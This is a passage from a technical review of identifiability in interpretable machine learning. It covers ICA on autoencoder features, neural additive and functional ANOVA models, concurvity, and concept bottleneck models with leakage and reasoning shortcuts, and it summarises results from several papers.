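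The theorem applies to models with identical outputs, even if those outputs are incorrect. It can therefore apply to masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. They can't reconstruct the image perfectly, but there is a single best guess, the average of all images that fit the visible part, and models that reach it have identical outputs. In practice, outputs are only approximately identical, as *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out for classifiers and related models.

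Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the earlier layers of language models, but their proof appears to have a gap. They treat the last layer's features as the shared output, although these are unique only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances. Using the log-odds of the tokens as the output would repair the argument, but the limit on stretching would then have to cover the output layer too.

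### Removing the rotation

Their second theorem applies linear ICA to features that are already unique up to a linear map, with error ε. Whitening makes the features uncorrelated with equal variance, which reduces the linear map to a rotation. ICA then removes the rotation by making the features as non-Gaussian as possible. The resulting features are unique up to order and sign, with an error of Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε.

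The theorem requires ICA to have a clear optimum, which rules out Gaussian features. It doesn't require the features to be independent, because it guarantees only that separate networks will learn matching features. Since both steps are linear, engineers can add them to the encoder and undo them in the decoder's first layer without changing any output.

The third theorem assumes that the true latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances. If an autoencoder's decoder also nearly preserves distances and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, its features match the latent variables up to a rotation. Applying ICA to the features makes them match up to order and sign, again with a bounded error. If the true process distorts distances, a network that satisfies the first two theorems can return the same wrong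 features in every run.

### A moving square

Nelson and colleagues use a white square on a black background to show that a process can preserve distances. Moving the square slightly to the right turns a thin strip white on one side and an equal strip black on the other. The area that changes depends on the size of the square and the length of the step, but not on where the square starts. Equal steps in position therefore change the picture equally. (The calculation uses slightly blurred edges, because the distance between two sharp pictures grows with the square root of the step.)

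If the square's size also varies, this no longer holds exactly. A larger square has longer edges, so moving it by one unit changes more pixels. If the sizes have an upper limit and a positive lower limit, the stretching is bounded and the third theorem still applies in principle. But for a square that moves in both directions and changes size, the error bound is informative only if the largest square is less than 1 per cent larger than the smallest.

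### Which restrictions are too weak

A decoder that preserves only angles covers the square at all sizes. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, asked how much freedom a decoder can have if the latent variables are independent and there is no side information. Their results, together with older ones, give this ranking:

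| The decoder must preserve | Are the features unique? |
|---|---|
| Straight lines (linear) | Yes, if at most one latent variable is Gaussian |
| Local distances (isometric) | Yes, under similar conditions |
| Angles (conformal) | Yes, under similar conditions |
| Right angles between the effects of the latent variables (orthogonal) | Not always, but gradual local changes are impossible |
| Volume | No |
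| Nothing, apart from being smooth and invertible | No |

"Unique" here allows for reordering, reversed signs, rescaling and shifts.

A conformal decoder can stretch some regions more than others, but at each point it stretches equally in all directions. The rectangle pictures fit this description if the features are √w and √h rather than w and h. In a slightly blurred picture, the rate of change is proportional to the square root of the total length of the moving edges, so it is proportional to √h when the width changes and to √w when the height changes. With √w and √h as the features, both rates are proportional to √(wh), and the two changes affect different pixels except at the corners. A network restricted to conformal decoders could therefore recover √w and √h from enough pictures, without labels or side information, if width and height are independent and vary within fixed limits.

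An orthogonal decoder can also stretch by different amounts in different directions, which allows more wrong solutions. For example, points spread evenly over a globe have independent latitudes and longitudes wherever we place the poles, so we can't tell from the data which poles are correct. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that most orthogonal decoders are identifiable. They prove the weaker result that a solution can't change gradually while staying orthogonal, fixed near the edges of the latent range, and consistent with the data.

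Preserving volume is too weak a constraint even for that. If we picture the possible widths and heights as a square filled with liquid, stirring near the centre preserves every area and keeps the distribution uniform, but it mixes width with height. Buchholz and colleagues construct similar changes for any latent distribution with a sufficiently smooth density, so the problem remains even if the designer knows the distribution.

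### Tests on retrained networks

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits. They controlled how much the decoder distorted distances by varying the activation function from the usual ReLU to a straight line. The less distortion there was, the better the two sets of features agreed after the best rotation. Agreement was best with the straight line, but this was expected because the whole network is then linear. A linear autoencoder with their orthogonal layers finds the plane of greatest variation, which is already known to be unique up to rotation.

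The team then compared four pairs of larger networks. They measured the error as the average distance between a pair's two representations of the same input, divided by the largest distance between any two representations. The table shows this error for three of the pairs after different kinds of alignment. For the ICA column, the team ran ICA on each network separately and then only reordered the features and changed their signs, whereas they fitted the rotation and the linear map with access to both networks.

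| Pair | Reordering only | ICA | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For Pythia, ICA lowered the error by 0.017 and the fitted rotation lowered it by 0.069, so ICA achieved 25 per cent of the possible improvement. It achieved 59 per cent for the masked autoencoders, 40 per cent for ResNet-18 and 38 per cent for the fourth pair. ICA therefore finds part of the shared axes without using the other network, but the features of the two Pythia models still differ almost as much after ICA as before.

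For the masked autoencoders, the theory predicts agreement up to a rotation, but fitting a general linear map left only a third as much error as fitting a rotation. A linear map would fit somewhat better in any case, because it has more freedom and the team measured the error on the data they used for fitting. The rest of the improvement suggests that these networks stretch distances more than the theorem allows.

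### A plain autoencoder with ICA

To test the third theorem, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image data sets with known latent variables and applied ICA to the features. The table shows modularity, which is 1 if each feature contains information about only one latent variable. The specialised models are three autoencoders designed for disentanglement, and the last column shows QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete features.

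| Data set | Plain | Plain with ICA | Best specialised model | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

ICA, a simple linear step, raised the average from 0.39 to 0.65. It helped least on MPI3D, the only set of real photographs. QLAE did at least as well on every data set, so Nelson and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art results holds only among models with continuous features. Plain autoencoders with ICA also spread each latent variable over more features than two of the specialised models did.

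The scores are best cases because the team used the true latent variables to choose the training settings, as did the study that supplied the other models' scores. The team also skipped whitening because the networks had twice as many features as latent variables, so the experiment departs from the theorem's procedure.

### Cell images from new batches

The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists use such images to test whether switching off a gene changes the cells. But cells also look different from plate to plate for technical reasons, and a classifier that relies on these differences fails on new plates.

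Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones and tested them on plates they had not used for training. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen altered example above an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Features | EIF3H gene | PLK1 gene | Average of six genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.682 | 0.803 | 0.690 |
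| Whitened | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.717 |
| Whitened, random rotation | 0.725 | 0.792 | 0.703 |
| Whitened, ICA | 0.749 | 0.815 | 0.733 |

The representations in the last three rows contain the same information, because a rotation can be undone. Their scores differ because the classifiers are decision trees, which test one feature at a time and so depend on the choice of axes. ICA gave the best score for all six genes, although most of the gain over the original features came from whitening.

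ICA also concentrated the useful information in fewer features. The most important quarter of the features predicted the alteration 39 per cent better than the rest did, whereas in the original representation the difference was 16 per cent. This is consistent with ICA separating biological from technical variation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true latent variables of these cells.

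## Networks that add up separate effects of their inputs

The additive decoders in the previous section add up the effects of hidden variables. A network can also add up the effects of inputs whose meanings are already known, such as a patient's age or a borrower's debts. Even then, it may be unclear how much of the output to attribute to each input.

### One curve per input

A generalised additive model predicts an outcome y from K inputs with the formula

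g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K).

E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and g is a fixed function, such as the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Each fᵢ depends on one input, so a reader can plot it as a curve. In linear regression, all the curves are straight lines.

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used a separate small neural network to learn each curve and trained all the networks together. Plots of these curves show exactly how the model computes its predictions. In a model of Californian house prices, for example, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. Standard networks tend to smooth out such jumps, so they also tried hidden units that multiply the input by e^w instead of w, which makes steep slopes easier to learn.

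Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another still changes no prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and add the subtracted averages to β.

They compared the models on four data sets. The first two columns show the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (higher is better). The last two show the typical size of the error (lower is better).

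| Model | Deaths in intensive care | Card fraud | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The neural additive model was about as accurate as the unrestricted network on the first two tasks, but its errors were 14 per cent larger for house prices and 5 per cent larger for credit scores. One likely reason is that it cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

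### Interactions make the curves ambiguous

Designers can add interactions by including functions of two inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). The parts are then no longer unique, even for someone who knows the whole function exactly. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give this example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2).

The two sides are the same function, but the curve for x₁ rises on the left and falls on the right. A reader who looks only at that curve would draw opposite conclusions from two models that always give the same output.

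Functional ANOVA, named after the statistical method "analysis of variance", removes this freedom with a centring rule. For independent inputs, every curve must average zero, and every interaction must average zero over either of its inputs while the other stays fixed. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ then has these values:

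| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The overall average is 1.25. The row averages are 0.75 below and 0.75 above it, so the main effect of x₁ is −0.75 or +0.75. By symmetry, x₂ has the same main effect. The remainder is the interaction, which is +0.25 when the inputs are equal and −0.25 when they differ. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the parts add up to 1.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 3.

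Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 therefore adds 1.5 on average, although the coefficient of x₁ in the formula is 1. The coefficient gives the effect when x₂ is 0, while the main effect averages this with the effect of 2 when x₂ is 1. The centring rule is a convention for dividing up a known function, and it assigns as little variation as possible to the interactions. The curves have no hidden true values for the rule to recover, unlike the latent variables in earlier sections.

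The rule also connects these models to SHAP, a popular post hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Park and colleagues cite a proof that, for independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, each input's SHAP value is 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875. The two values add up to 1.75, the difference between the output, 3, and the average output, 1.25.

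### Purifying a trained model

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, present an algorithm that rewrites a trained model to follow the centring rule without changing its predictions. It requires each part of the model to be a table of values, as in models built from decision trees. In the example, the table for x₁x₂ contains three zeros and a one, and purification takes three steps:

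1. The row averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtract them from the table and add them to the curve for x₁.
2. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. Move them to the curve for x₂.
3. The table now contains only +0.25 and −0.25. Centre both curves and move their averages to the constant.

If all combinations of values are equally common, one pass is enough. Otherwise, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm repeats the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

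Purification can change an interpretation considerably. In a model of Californian house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean because it contained part of each variable's separate effect. Purification removed the problem.

Lengerich and colleagues also use purification to reinterpret a study of random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. The study simulated several kinds of genetic interaction, and its results suggested that the forests were bad at learning them. One simulation used x₁x₂ and another used x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After purification, the two have equally strong interactions, but the second has main effects three times as strong. The forests may therefore be able to learn interactions but be biased towards those between inputs with strong main effects.

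### The answer depends on the inputs and the scale

The main effect of x₁ is an average over x₂, so it changes with the distribution of x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1.9 on average if x₂ is 1 in 90 per cent of cases, but 1.1 if x₂ is 1 in 10 per cent. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore get different curves from the same model.

Correlation between the inputs matters too. Lengerich and colleagues use a more general rule that weights each combination of inputs by how often it occurs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each still take the value 1 in half of cases, but are equal to each other in 80 per cent of cases. The main effects stay at ±0.75, but the interaction becomes +0.1 when the inputs are equal and −0.4 when they differ.

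Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the true distribution of the inputs, which users have to estimate. They tried three estimates on models that predict reoffending or imitate COMPAS, the risk tool that Rudin discusses. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the estimate, so anyone who publishes curves of these effects should state which distribution they used.

Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale of the output. The area of a rectangle is w × h, so the effect of the width depends on the height. But the logarithm of the area is log w + log h, which has no interaction.

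### Inputs that can replace each other

The centring rule assumes that the function is known, but the data may not determine it. If every rectangle in the training data is a square, the formulas 4w, 4h and 2w + 2h all give the right perimeter. Centring doesn't help choose between them because they are different functions, which give 12, 16 and 14 for a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of functions gᵢ and a constant c₀, not all zero, such that

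c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_K(x_K) = 0

for every example in the data. Adding these functions to a model's curves, and c₀ to its constant, leaves all of its predictions on those examples unchanged. If the equation holds only approximately, the data do favour one set of curves, but small amounts of noise can change them a lot.

Concurvity can occur even when inputs are uncorrelated, so checking their correlations isn't enough to detect it. If x₁ follows a standard normal distribution and x₂ = |x₁|, the two inputs are uncorrelated, but the curve |x₁| can replace the curve x₂. Concurvity also occurs in forecasting models that add a daily and a weekly pattern. Anything that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a flexible weekly curve can take over part of the daily one. Siems and colleagues fitted a very flexible model of this kind and found rapid oscillations in both curves that cancelled each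 other out.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

λ × the average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of inputs.

Corr is the correlation between the values of two curves over the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the Californian house prices, they trained neural additive models from 60 random starting points with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. The curves for the number of households and the population had largely cancelled each other out, and the penalty made both nearly flat. Overall, the importance of each input, measured by how much its curve varies, differed less between runs with the penalty.

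For closely related inputs, such as latitude and longitude, the penalty tended to make the model use only one of the two, but not always the same one. Siems and colleagues prove that concurvity is impossible among models whose curves are all uncorrelated, but this does not make the solution unique. For the squares, a model with the curve 4w and a flat curve for h has no penalty, and neither does one with the curve 4h and a flat curve for w.

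The penalty can also count against the correct curves. If width and height are correlated but not identical, exact data determine the curves 2w and 2h. These are correlated too, so a model that learns them is penalized. Lower concurvity makes curves easier to read separately, but doesn't show that they are correct.

### Tensor-product networks

Park and colleagues build the centring rule into the network, so that it holds throughout training. Each curve is a weighted sum of smooth steps of the form

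φ(x) = [1 − σ((x − b)/γ)] + c · σ((x − b)/γ),

where σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The network learns the position b and the width γ of each step, and the formula sets c so that φ averages zero. For example, if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there is a sharp step at 0.75, then φ is 1 below the step and −3 above it. The average is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

An interaction is a weighted sum of products such as φ(x₁)φ(x₂), known as tensor products. Since each factor averages to zero, the product also averages to zero over either input. Training can therefore adjust the positions, widths and weights freely without breaking the zero-average rule. Park and colleagues prove that enough of these terms can approximate any function that satisfies this rule and has no infinitely steep slopes.

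The stability score compares ten versions of each component, obtained by training each model on ten random samples of the data. The score is 0 if the versions are identical. The table shows the results for Californian house prices. Neural basis models are a variant of neural additive models that build all their curves from a shared set of functions.

| Model | Instability, curves only | Error, curves only | Instability, with interactions | Error, with interactions |
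|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-product network | 0.012 | 0.614 | 0.035 | 0.512 |
| Neural additive model | 0.045 | 0.659 | 0.071 | 0.525 |
| Neural basis model | 0.039 | 0.594 | 0.075 | 0.502 |

Across nine data sets, the tensor-product network was the most stable in 17 of 18 such comparisons. When it included interactions, it tied with unrestricted boosted trees for the best average rank in accuracy, but the trees were clearly more accurate on the house prices, with an error of 0.452. The neural additive model may have been at a disadvantage, since Agarwal and colleagues had reported a lower error for it on these data, 0.562, using different settings.

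The centring rule can't fully explain the difference in stability. Without interactions, only constants can move between the curves of a known function, so smoother curves may account for much of the advantage in the first column of results. There is more direct evidence that the rule stabilises models with interactions: when Park and colleagues removed it from their own network, the components became highly unstable.

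They also tested whether a component's size indicates whether it is real. On three simulated data sets, they ranked all main effects and interactions by size and measured how well the ranking separated those in the true formula from the rest, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. The tensor-product network scored between 0.94 and 1. The neural additive model with interactions scored between 0.31 and 0.38, which means it tended to rank nonexistent effects above real ones.

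The number of interactions limits the method. One of the larger data sets has 699 inputs, which form almost 244,000 possible pairs, so Park and colleagues had to use another method to select pairs before training. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the same centred building blocks in a network that learns a distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each.

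The uniqueness theorem behind these networks treats the inputs as independent. It compares functions on all combinations of input values, including those that never occur in the data, so it doesn't solve the problem of the squares. For example, Park and colleagues trained a tensor-product network to predict the gender label of a photograph from 39 other attributes, and found that its curves for "no beard" and "wearing lipstick" could contradict common sense. When they required both attributes to count towards "female", the curves changed greatly but the accuracy hardly did, probably because other attributes, such as make-up, carry much of the same information.

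### A linear part and a free network

Semi-structured models combine a linear formula with an unrestricted network so that the coefficients remain readable while the network fits what the formula cannot. But the network can also learn linear effects. The function x + x² could be split into a linear part x and a network part x², which gives a coefficient of 1, or into 3x and x² − 2x, which gives a coefficient of 3.

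Orthogonalisation makes the division unique. After training, it fits a linear regression to the network's outputs on the training data, moves the fitted line into the linear part, and leaves the network only the remainder. If the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the best line for x² is 2x − 1/3, so the model becomes

−1/3 + 3x + (x² − 2x + 1/3).

Starting from 3x and x² − 2x gives the same result. As with purification, the answer depends on the data. With the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the coefficient would be 5.

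Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, adapt this method, which David Rügamer had proposed in 2023. They start with a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of the inputs determines the distribution of the outcome, and add a correction νᵢ to every input:

η = β₀ + Σ βᵢ (xᵢ + νᵢ(x)).

A neural network computes each correction from all the inputs, so it can represent interactions. The user sets a limit L on how quickly the corrections can change with the inputs. If L is 0, the model is linear after orthogonalisation. If L is below 1, the corrected input xᵢ + νᵢ(x) always rises with xᵢ. Even when βᵢ is positive, the prediction may still fall as xᵢ rises, because xᵢ also affects the corrections to the other inputs.

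Splittgerber and colleagues tested the model on the fuel consumption of 385 cars, where a limit between 0.65 and 0.9 worked best. A model trained on these data had a negative log-likelihood of 2.38, against 2.70 for the linear model (lower is better). Its coefficients were similar to the linear model's, although the one for horsepower was −2.49 instead of −3.29. Plots of the 20 best models for each split of the data show that the coefficients varied much less after orthogonalisation.

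A stroke data set was harder. The best limit was about 14, which let the network depart far from the linear formula. The coefficient for hypertension rose from 1.23 in the linear model to 4.09, and orthogonalisation reduced the variation between models for only four of the nine inputs. Fixing the coefficients during training kept them closer to the linear model's, but raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.116 to 0.369. The design therefore works best when a linear model is already nearly right.

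The uniqueness proof shows that models with the same predictions on the training data have the same linear part and the same sum of weighted corrections. The coefficients are unique only if no input is a weighted sum of the others. The individual corrections are not unique, because a change in β₁ν₁ can offset a change in β₂ν₂.

This affects a score that Splittgerber and colleagues propose for each input, which is the share of the variation in xᵢ + νᵢ(x) that comes from xᵢ. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that βᵢ describes the input's effect well. In the stroke model with fixed coefficients, body mass index scored 1.00, yet its effect on the predictions was clearly nonlinear. The corrections to other inputs, such as hypertension and heart disease, contained that effect.

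## Tying features to human concepts through labels and interventions

The additive networks in the previous section are readable because every input already has a name. Pixels have no useful names, so an image network has to compute named quantities to be readable in the same way. People can supply the names by labelling examples, changing one latent variable at a time, or collecting examples that share a property.

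### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder g predicts a list of concepts from the input x, and a classifier f, called the head, computes the output from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The training data need a label for every concept as well as for the output. In CUB, a set of bird photographs, each image has 112 yes-or-no labels for the bird's appearance, and the task is to identify which of 200 species it shows. If the model fails to detect a plumage feature, a user can correct that concept, and the head then recomputes the species prediction.

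Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels and the head learns from the true concepts. Sequential training uses the same encoder but trains the head on the encoder's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

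λ × (concept loss) + (task loss),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. They call a model hard if it is trained independently and passes only zeros and ones to the head. A soft model is trained jointly and passes probabilities, and a logit model passes log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

Concept labels settle which unit stands for which concept, and whether the unit rises or falls with it. No guarantee without labels can do that. But a label says only on which side of a threshold an example lies. Suppose people label rectangles "wide" or "not wide", and a soft unit returns these values:

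| Rectangle | Unit for "wide" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Wide and tall | 0.95 | 1 |
| Wide and short | 0.85 | 1 |
| Narrow and tall | 0.15 | 0 |
| Narrow and short | 0.05 | 0 |

The rounded predictions are perfect, but the head can recover the height from the exact value. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit could even encode the whole input and still predict its concept perfectly.

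### Measuring leakage

Researchers call this extra information "leakage". In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Joint training rewards the model for encoding any clue about the spread in the unit for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases that clue, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

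Their measure of concepts-task leakage compares how much a unit reveals about the output with how much the true concept reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the output y in bits, and the mutual information I(c, y) is how much of it knowing c removes. For example, let y be "c₁ or c₂", where the two concepts are independent and each is present in half of cases. Then H(y) is 0.81 bits, and knowing the true c₁ removes 0.31 bits, or 38 per cent. A unit for c₁ that also fully encodes c₂ removes all the uncertainty, so its leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A second score, for interconcept leakage, compares pairs of units in the same way.

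Measuring ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy on three artificial data sets. The last column shows how much less accurate the model's head is on the true concepts than a head trained on them from the start.

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
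| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The last model predicts every concept and output correctly. But replacing its concept values with the true zeros and ones makes about two thirds of its outputs wrong, because its head had learned to rely on something other than the concepts.

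Across eight data settings, the concepts-task score's correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older score, computed by training extra networks to predict each concept from the units for the others, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Parisini and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as a coarse test that can miss leakage, which limits the comparison. Their scores also use only one or two units at a time, so they could miss information spread over several.

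Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and values above about 10 often harmed learning of the task. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Designers usually choose a linear head to make the model easier to read, but using one on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

Hard models avoid leakage in this analysis because their encoder never learns from the output labels and the head receives only zeros and ones. But they lose accuracy when concepts are missing. On CUB, a head given the true values of all the concepts classified every bird correctly, but it reached only 84 per cent accuracy when some concepts were removed.

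Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a vector. Their accuracy on CUB stays about the same when designers remove up to 90 per cent of the concepts, so most of that accuracy cannot depend on the named concepts. Their training also includes corrections, and Parisini and colleagues found that some models learned to put more information about the output into the vector that a correction selects. Improvement after a correction is therefore poor evidence that such a model uses the concept as people understand it.

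### Narrowing the bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the input X that remains in unit Zⱼ once the concept Cⱼ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the unit's value and a target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. It therefore pulls the unit towards 3 for every wide rectangle, whatever its height. The encoder also adds random noise, which makes it hard for the head to use any small differences that remain.

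The targets also give corrections a clear meaning. In an ordinary bottleneck model that uses log-odds, certainty corresponds to an infinite value, so practitioners set a corrected unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual values. With the penalty, they can set it to −3 or 3. But the penalty can't supply missing concepts. If the task depends on height and people have labelled only "wide", the model must either lose accuracy or incur the penalty.

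Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the total information about the input in the concepts instead. Their objective, to be maximised, is

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where Z is the layer before the concepts C. They tested two approximations of it on CUB and two other image collections, AwA2 and aPY. The table shows task accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

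| Data and model | No penalty | First version | Second version | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, hard, independent | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 91.9 |
| CUB, soft, joint | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 91.9 |
| AwA2, hard, independent | 83.6 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 89.3 |
| AwA2, soft, joint | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| aPY, soft, joint | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 86.6 |

The penalty helped on CUB and aPY but made several models slightly worse on AwA2, so Galliamov and colleagues' claim that it consistently improves performance is too strong. On CUB, it closed only a small part of the gap to the unrestricted network.

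They also report much less leakage, although the objective doesn't target leakage about the task. If the concepts reveal one more bit about the output, the term I(C; Y) rises by one bit and the penalty by β bits, so the leak still improves the objective when β is below 1. The penalty by Almudévar and colleagues is better targeted, because it always increases with information that the concept itself doesn't explain.

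### Shortcuts

Concept labels are expensive, so some designers train only on output labels and rely on a logical rule to give the concepts their meaning. Suppose each example has two hidden yes-or-no properties, a and b, and the label is "a XOR b", which is 1 if exactly one of them is present. An encoder could invert both:

| True a, b | Learned concepts | Label from the true concepts | Label from the learned concepts |
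|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts the labels well from concepts with the wrong meaning.

There are other shortcuts besides inversion. For each row of the table, two pairs of concept values give the right label, so 2⁴ = 16 encoders fit the data perfectly, and 15 of them are wrong. One of these outputs (0, 0) whenever a and b are equal and (0, 1) whenever they differ, so its output doesn't reveal the value of either concept. If a and b come from separate inputs and the encoder processes each input on its own, inversion is the only shortcut left. A single example with a label for a would then rule it out, as would a second task that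 uses the same concepts, such as "a and b".

Many more shortcuts are possible when the head has to learn its rule too. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept is an invertible function of a different true concept, and the head undoes these functions before applying the right rule. Under this definition, inverting a and b is harmless if the head learned the rule, because a reader has to work out the meaning of unlabelled concepts anyway. It is still a shortcut if the designer fixed the rule and reads the concepts by their intended names. Even with this more generous definition, only eight of the 168 combinations of an encoder and a rule that fit all four rows of XOR have the intended semantics. In a task with small handwritten digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

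Their theorem gives conditions under which training must find the right concepts and the right rule. It makes three assumptions:

- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The head never becomes more confident by mixing two sets of concept values that lead to different labels.

The theorem's condition concerns encoders and heads that give definite answers rather than probabilities. If none of them is a shortcut, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics, including models that return probabilities. Only the order of the concepts and an invertible relabelling of each remain undetermined. Checking the condition requires knowing the true rule and which combinations of concepts occur in the training data.

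The team tested models that received no concept labels on two tasks with pairs of handwritten digits. Predicting the sum of the digits provably allows no shortcuts. Predicting only whether the sum is odd allows many, because a model only needs to detect whether each digit is odd. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and equal 1 for perfect predictions.

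| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (given the rule) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The same kinds of model recovered the digits in the first task but not in the second, although they predicted the labels about equally well in both. The self-explaining network violates the theorem's assumptions, which may explain its lower score on the sum. DeepProbLog was given the rule but still failed on the second task. Popular remedies such as reconstructing the input or encouraging the model to use all concept values did not help either. Contrastive training kept different digits from merging into one concept but did not make the concepts more accurate.

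Another experiment shows what concept labels do not constrain. The team trained a concept bottleneck model on pairs of digits, leaving out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, and then tested the model on those pairs.

| Labels used in training, besides the output | F1 on familiar pairs | F1 on missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
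| All concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All concepts and examples of the rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without concept labels, the model can learn an encoder that maps odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0, and a head that subtracts the second value from the first. The resulting answers are correct for every training pair but wrong for every pair left out of training. Labeling all the digits rules out this encoder, but the head can still learn a wrong rule for combinations absent from training.

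### Changing one latent variable at a time

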